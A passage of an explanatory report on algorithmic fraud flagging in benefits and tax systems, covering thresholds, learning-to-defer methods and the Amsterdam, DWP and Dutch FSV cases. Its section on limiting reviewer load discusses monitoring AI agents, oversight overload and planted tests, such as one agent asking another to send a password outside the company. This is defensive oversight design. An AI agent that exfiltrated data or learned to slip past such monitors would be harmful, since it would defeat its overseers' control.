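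A cap limits each day's flags to the highest-scoring cases, up to the number that reviewers can handle. This prevents overload even if nobody has estimated *k*, but an agency should not flag cases just to reach the cap. On a quiet day, the ninetieth-highest score might belong to someone with a 4% chance of having done anything wrong. An agency can avoid flagging such people by also setting a minimum threshold.

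The agency can also use the cap to work out whether more reviewers would be worth the money. If the cap forces it to ignore cases with a 15% chance of being real, one more review would bring a net gain of 0.15 × £4,220 − £280, or £353. As the agency hires, the strongest case it has to ignore becomes less likely to be real, and it can stop hiring when the net gain from one more review reaches zero.

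Some agencies may prefer to increase capacity with AI assistance. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can let an overloaded team catch up only if AI-assisted cases take less human time in total, including later corrections, and the team uses AI on enough cases. Suppose 120 cases arrive each day and the team can clear 100 by hand. If an AI-assisted case takes 70% of the usual time, the backlog will keep growing unless the team uses AI on more than 56% of cases.

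Lighter scrutiny lowers *C*. An agency can also set a separate threshold for each step, so that the weakest flags lead only to the mildest measures. Suppose £80 of the £120 cost of scrutiny comes from suspending payments, and suspension saves an extra £400 when the case is real. Suspension is worthwhile only if the risk is above 80 / 480, or 16.7%. Without suspension, *B* is £3,600 and *C* is £140, so the agency should start asking questions at a risk of 9.4%. People between the two thresholds would keep their income while they answered questions.

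### Matching cases to reviewers

Two research methods can also be used to decide who should handle each case. Both belong to a field called learning to defer, in which software learns when to leave a decision to a person.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method for assigning fraud alerts to analysts. One model estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then assigns the day's cases to get the best expected result without exceeding anyone's workload. The method needs only one analyst's verdict on each past case, so it can learn from ordinary records.

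The researchers tested DeCCaF on artificial bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one of the six scenarios, where wrongly rejecting an applicant had the lowest cost, it did no better than assigning cases at random.

In the main scenarios, one missed fraud counted as much as wrongly rejecting about 17 or 18 legitimate applicants. The researchers derived this ratio from a target false positive rate of 5%, not from what a rejected applicant loses. They also counted only wrong verdicts, so the calculation omits the scrutiny of people who are eventually cleared. An agency that used DeCCaF would need to put its own estimate of *C* into the calculation, because otherwise it would be optimizing for an incomplete account of the harm.

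*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, software trained to decide whether a person or an AI should judge each image in a series, taking the person's tiredness into account. FALCON tracks how many images the person has already judged and works within upper and lower limits on that number. It can give a hard image to a rested person but send an equally hard one to the AI when the person is tired.

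FALCON was more accurate than four earlier methods whatever share of the work went to the person, and it also worked with patterns of tiredness that were not in its training data. But the people were simulated. Their accuracy rose briefly, then fell, and never recovered during a session. The tests also used images such as tissue samples, not fraud files. FALCON counts all errors equally, although a missed fraud and a wrongly refused claim may do very different amounts of harm.

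Both methods let the AI decide the cases that people do not. A benefits agency could then refuse someone's claim because every reviewer was busy or tired. It would be safer to let the software choose only which reviewer sees a case and when, and to leave a case unflagged if nobody has time to examine it properly.

### Limits on what one person may bear

Some people would reject the whole calculation. The £4,000 gained from catching a fraud is spread across taxpayers, who each save a tiny fraction of a penny, while the £5,000 lost through a wrong decision falls on one innocent person. Adding these together treats the public as a single person who accepts a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, but the claimant who loses a home gets nothing back. Philosophers call this problem the separateness of persons, and John Rawls made it a central criticism of utilitarianism.

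Defenders of the sum can reply that nobody knows in advance who will be wrongly flagged. If a system flags 1% of innocent people and wrongly refuses 2% of those, each innocent person has a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing £5,000, an average loss of £1. Many people might accept that for a benefits system that wastes less money. This reply is weaker if the risk is uneven. In Rotterdam, a struggling single mother could see that she was much more likely to be investigated than other people, and she had little reason to accept a bargain that mostly benefited them.

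A better reply is to limit what the system may do to any one person, and to use the sum only within those limits. An agency could decide never to suspend payments before someone has had a chance to respond, flag the same innocent person more than twice a year, or expose any group to more than a fixed risk of wrongful refusal. If that last limit were 1 in 20,000 a year, the system above would break it, however much it saved. The agency could comply by flagging 0.25% of innocent people instead of 1%, or by reducing wrong decisions from 2% of false flags to 0.5%.

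Someone has to choose the limit on an innocent person's risk of being flagged, and a limit of 1 in 20,000 will miss some fraud that a limit of 1 in 10,000 would catch. The agency therefore still faces a trade-off, but it has to defend openly how much risk it thinks an innocent person should bear.

The objection does not always favour fewer flags, because missed cases can have victims too. If the agency compares the worst loss to any one person on each side, a claimant losing a home outweighs a taxpayer losing a fraction of a penny, which supports strict limits on fraud flags. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, the comparison is between a child's life and a frightening visit from the police. Someone who refuses to add up harms across people could still support a low threshold there, provided the police came to ask questions and not to accuse.

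## Testing, correcting and deleting flags

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a system can flag the wrong people, and a mistaken flag can stay on file for years. An operator can prevent some of this harm by testing the system before launch. It can prevent more by limiting what happens to flagged people and deleting flags that are no longer needed.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over choosing which applications to investigate. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people and find more errors, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

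The model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and previous benefit claims. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and aimed to spread wrongful investigations equally across groups. A council of benefit recipients and advocates still wanted the city to stop, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

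The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few agencies do.

| Who chose the applications | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals, women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals, men |
| Model after reweighting | No difference between Dutch and non-Dutch nationals |
| Model in the live pilot, 2023 | Dutch nationals, women |

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data to give less weight to errors by people with non-Western nationalities and more to errors by people with Western ones. In internal tests, the new model also seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

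In the pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and a caseworker reviewed each one as well. The model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look. Journalists who analysed the model found that it wrongly flagged parents more often, which the city had not checked. The city ended the pilot in November 2023 because it could not rule out discrimination. It had spent about €535,000. The project's manager had wanted another 12 months to improve the model.

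The reason the bias changed direction is unclear. One possible cause is that the training data covered only people the city had chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered new applicants in general. Chance may also have contributed. If a model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 13% of 800 women, the 24-person gap could be a coincidence. A pilot of this size can therefore reveal a large bias but might miss a small one.

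After stopping the pilot, the city went back to relying on caseworkers for the selection, although it had also found their choices to be biased.

### What a pilot should measure

When a model and caseworkers assess the same applications, the decisions on which they disagree are the ones that would change if the model replaced the caseworkers. The figures below are invented.

| Flagged by | Applications | Errors found | Applicants cleared |
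|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Model only | 120 | 48 | 72 |
| Caseworkers only | 80 | 36 | 44 |
| Neither | 1,300 | Unknown | Unknown |

If the city switched to the model, it would find 12 more errors and investigate 28 more innocent people. The 50 cleared applicants whom both methods flagged would have been investigated either way. To estimate how many errors both methods miss, the city would have to investigate a random sample of the 1,300 applicants neither flagged.

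For each cleared applicant, the pilot should record payment delays, demands for evidence and hours spent responding. A silent pilot, in which nobody acts on the model's flags, spares applicants these burdens, but the city can't measure them or tell which of the model's extra flags were false. An agency could start with a silent pilot to find any large bias, then act on a small number of flags while continuing to pay the people concerned.

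### The UK's Universal Credit models

In July 2025, the DWP was using only one machine learning model at scale, for Universal Credit advances. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the department had also piloted models for other risks, including undeclared partners and savings.

The Department for Work and Pensions published a fairness analysis of the advances model for 2024-25. It compares how often the model referred each group and how often those referrals were correct, meaning an employee then refused the advance. A figure of 2 means the outcome was twice as likely for that group as for the comparison group.

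| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The DWP considers a result good if both figures are above 1 or both are below it. This test is too weak, because couples pass it even though a referral of a couple is only about a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single claimant.

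Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as accurate as those of UK nationals, but there were more than twice as many per request, and so more than twice as many mistaken ones. Yet after seeing classified information, the IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, was satisfied that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. As in Amsterdam, leaving a trait out of a model does not guarantee equal treatment.

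The DWP promised to retrain the model. The department could not test for most legally protected traits, such as race, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about those traits.

Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, told MPs that the model had led employees to reject about 7,000 requests in three years. The DWP had not disclosed how many requests it flagged when the BBC reported on the system in January 2024, but its other figures give a rough upper limit on the share of flags that were correct. Flagged requests were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as a random sample. Fraud and error made up at most £60 million of the £800 million paid in advances in 2024-25, or 7.5%. If at most 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, then at most 22% of flags were correct, and at least 25,000 claimants were flagged and then cleared. This estimate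 could be far off if fraudulent requests tend to be unusually large or small. It also predates the effectiveness assessment in DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

### The end of routine suspensions

The DWP used to suspend Universal Credit claims while it investigated them. In a parliamentary debate (Parallel Parliament, 2022), an MP described 29 Bulgarian constituents whose payments the DWP's risk review team had stopped. One of them waited 11 months. The MP's account does not show that they were selected by a model.

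In January 2024 Neil Couling, a senior DWP official, told a UK Parliament committee, "We used to suspend all the cases, and now we don't suspend." He said the DWP had listened to claimants and MPs, and could check cases faster after clearing its pandemic backlog. It would still suspend anyone who did not respond.

The change was incomplete. Two weeks later a minister added that the DWP might also suspend payments where the risk of fraud or error was high, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2024). That month an adviser posting as BHCAC (2024) on a welfare rights forum reported that many clients' payments had stopped after a referral to the risk review team.

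A policy officer at the charity Z2K told Big Issue that claimants cannot formally challenge a suspension because it is not a decision to close the claim. An agency could solve this by ending every suspension automatically after, say, 14 days unless a named official renews it in writing. The claimant could then appeal against the renewal.

Compensation might also make agencies more careful. Qian (2025), in *Challenging a ‘Hurt First, Fix Later’ Algorithmic System*, argues that public authorities should owe welfare recipients a duty of care that covers an algorithm's design as well as its operation. Courts have not yet decided this. A class action over Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly accused welfare recipients, was settled without a ruling on negligence.

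### Telling people without revealing the method

The DWP argues that revealing too much about its algorithm would undermine its work against fraud, according to the BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. This is a good reason to keep exact scoring rules secret. If fraudsters learned that a new bank account raised the score, they would use an old one. Secrecy can also protect people who report fraud.

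A flagged person may be the only one who can explain what looks suspicious. Publishing the method lets outsiders find faults in it, as journalists did after Amsterdam released several versions of its model.

An agency can tell people what it is checking without telling them how it chose them. A letter could say that the agency is checking the claimant's rent, needs a tenancy agreement by a certain date and will keep paying until then, without mentioning a score. The DWP could send the same letter to flagged claimants and its control group, so employees would still not know which claimants had been flagged.

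Telling people about every flag would cause needless worry. If an employee reads a file for five minutes, clears it and keeps no record, a letter could do more harm than the check. The agency should notify people whenever it delays a payment, asks them for something or keeps the flag. It can delay the notice to protect evidence, but only until a date set in advance.

### Limiting what reviewers receive

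A company can add AI agents much faster than it can hire people to review their flags. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, examines failures that include oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene.

Suppose a monitor checks 500 actions a day from each agent and wrongly flags 0.4% of them, or two. If a reviewer can clear 100 flags a day but should receive no more than 80 to keep the queue short, one reviewer can supervise at most 40 agents. The company should hire another reviewer or improve the monitor before it adds a 41st agent.

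When reviewers can't take on more cases, an operator can make AI agents wait before taking risky actions. A benefits agency should not make claimants wait, because they need the money. It should instead pay the claims with the weakest flags without review.

Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation controls, systems that several organisations share, and systems on the open internet. A company can limit its own agents, but if a partner's agents also send work to its reviewers, it would need an agreement with the partner to limit those.

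Planted test cases can show whether the limit on daily flags is right. In a multi-agent system, the operator could have one agent ask another to send a fake password outside the company. This tests whether the monitor flags the request and whether a person stops it in time. The operator should also plant odd but harmless requests to see how many get blocked. If reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted dangers at 60 flags a day but only 60 of 100 at 80 flags a day, the limit should be nearer 60. The operator should keep planted cases out of the published totals and the training data.

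### The Dutch tax office's fraud register

From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax office recorded suspected and proven fraud in a register called FSV. Entries came from public tips, the police, other agencies and the office's own selection software. *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), counts 542,284 entries about at least 244,273 people, plus about 30,000 business owners. Nearly 1,800 of those people were children when the office added them to the register.

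Many entries in the register were wrong or out of date. About 80% of the tax returns staff checked needed correcting, so for a time they ticked the "fraud" box by default when they imported cases in bulk. This recorded honest mistakes as fraud. When an investigation found no fraud, staff often did not record this, so the suspicion remained. Some people on the register had committed fraud, but the missing results make it impossible to count the false flags from the register alone.

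Old entries could also make new ones look more serious. When staff added an entry, the software showed them how many the person already had. The reason, according to the office's privacy review, was that one tip counted for nothing but two could justify an investigation. An uncorrected false tip could therefore help trigger an investigation years later.

The tax office set a seven-year limit on keeping information in the register, but the oldest entries dated from 2000 because the office had copied them from an earlier register. Staff could hide an entry but not erase it. On the day the office shut the register down, it deleted 52% of the entries for being too old, though a backup survived.

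Tax inspectors, benefits staff, debt collectors and criminal investigators could consult the register. Some counter staff could see that a person was listed but not why. Employees could export 20,000 to 30,000 entries at once, with no rules on exports and no checks afterwards, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023). The spreadsheets reached staff who had no permission to use the register, and the office kept no log of who had viewed or exported what.

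People on the register could face closer checks, and the office automatically refused some of them a payment plan for their debts. Most did not know they were listed. The office also used the register to help build a risk model for benefits, and three of its sales tax models treated being listed as a sign of risk.

The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €3.7 million in April 2022, a record at the time, according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The fine included €1 million for having no legal basis, €750,000 for wrong and outdated information and €250,000 for keeping it too long, according to EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022). The total is about €14 for each person listed, far less than one unjustified investigation could cost them.

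### When a flag should expire

An agency should keep a flag only as long as using it to start a new check would do more good than harm. In the earlier threshold example, catching a real case gained £4,000, a false flag cost an innocent person £220 and a review cost £60. Suppose the gain halves each year as the information goes out of date. The table leaves out any damage to other reviews.

| Chance that the flag is right | Expected gain now | Expected cost | Keep for |
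|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | £1,200 | £214 | 2.5 years |
| 10% | £400 | £258 | 8 months |
| 1%, after a reviewer clears it | £40 | £278 | Delete at once |

A single seven-year limit would be far too long for all three. The agency may still need a sealed copy for appeals, compensation and audits, but the staff and models that select cases should not have access to it.

Deleting a flag from the original record does not correct the copies other offices hold. If an agency tells five offices that a flag was false and each has a 90% chance of acting on the message, there is a 59% chance that all five will. The agency should log every office that receives a flag and require each one to confirm that it has made the correction. Letting other offices look up the current entry instead of giving them copies would be safer still.

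The agency should keep a wrongly flagged case in the training data but relabel it as innocent. Suppose the agency investigates 100 people with a certain trait, confirms fraud in 30 cases and clears the other 70. If it deletes the cleared cases, every remaining example with that trait is a fraud case, and the model may learn that the trait almost always means fraud. The agency should leave out cases that are still unresolved. It must then retrain the model, because correcting the data does not change a model that has already learned from it.

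### Records an outsider would need

An outside auditor could check most of the count with the records below, if the agency removed people's names.

| Record | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Number of flags from each version of the model | The agency publishes savings but not flags |
| Result of each flag, with missing replies and open cases listed separately | One category combines closed and unresolved cases |
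| Days without payment for each cleared person | Only a median, which can hide a few very long waits |
| Flagged and cleared people in each group | Ratios without the numbers behind them |
| Results of planted cases, with the reviewer's workload that day | All the tests took place on quiet days |
| Everyone who received a flag, and when they confirmed its correction | Staff can export flags without leaving a record |
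| Expiry date of each flag | Flags remain in use after that date |

The DWP's risk review process had the second of these problems. In an answer on Parallel Parliament, a minister said the DWP had reinstated payments in about 3% of the cases reviewed. The other 97% included people still under investigation and closed claims, so the 3% does not measure how many of the people whose payments stopped were innocent.
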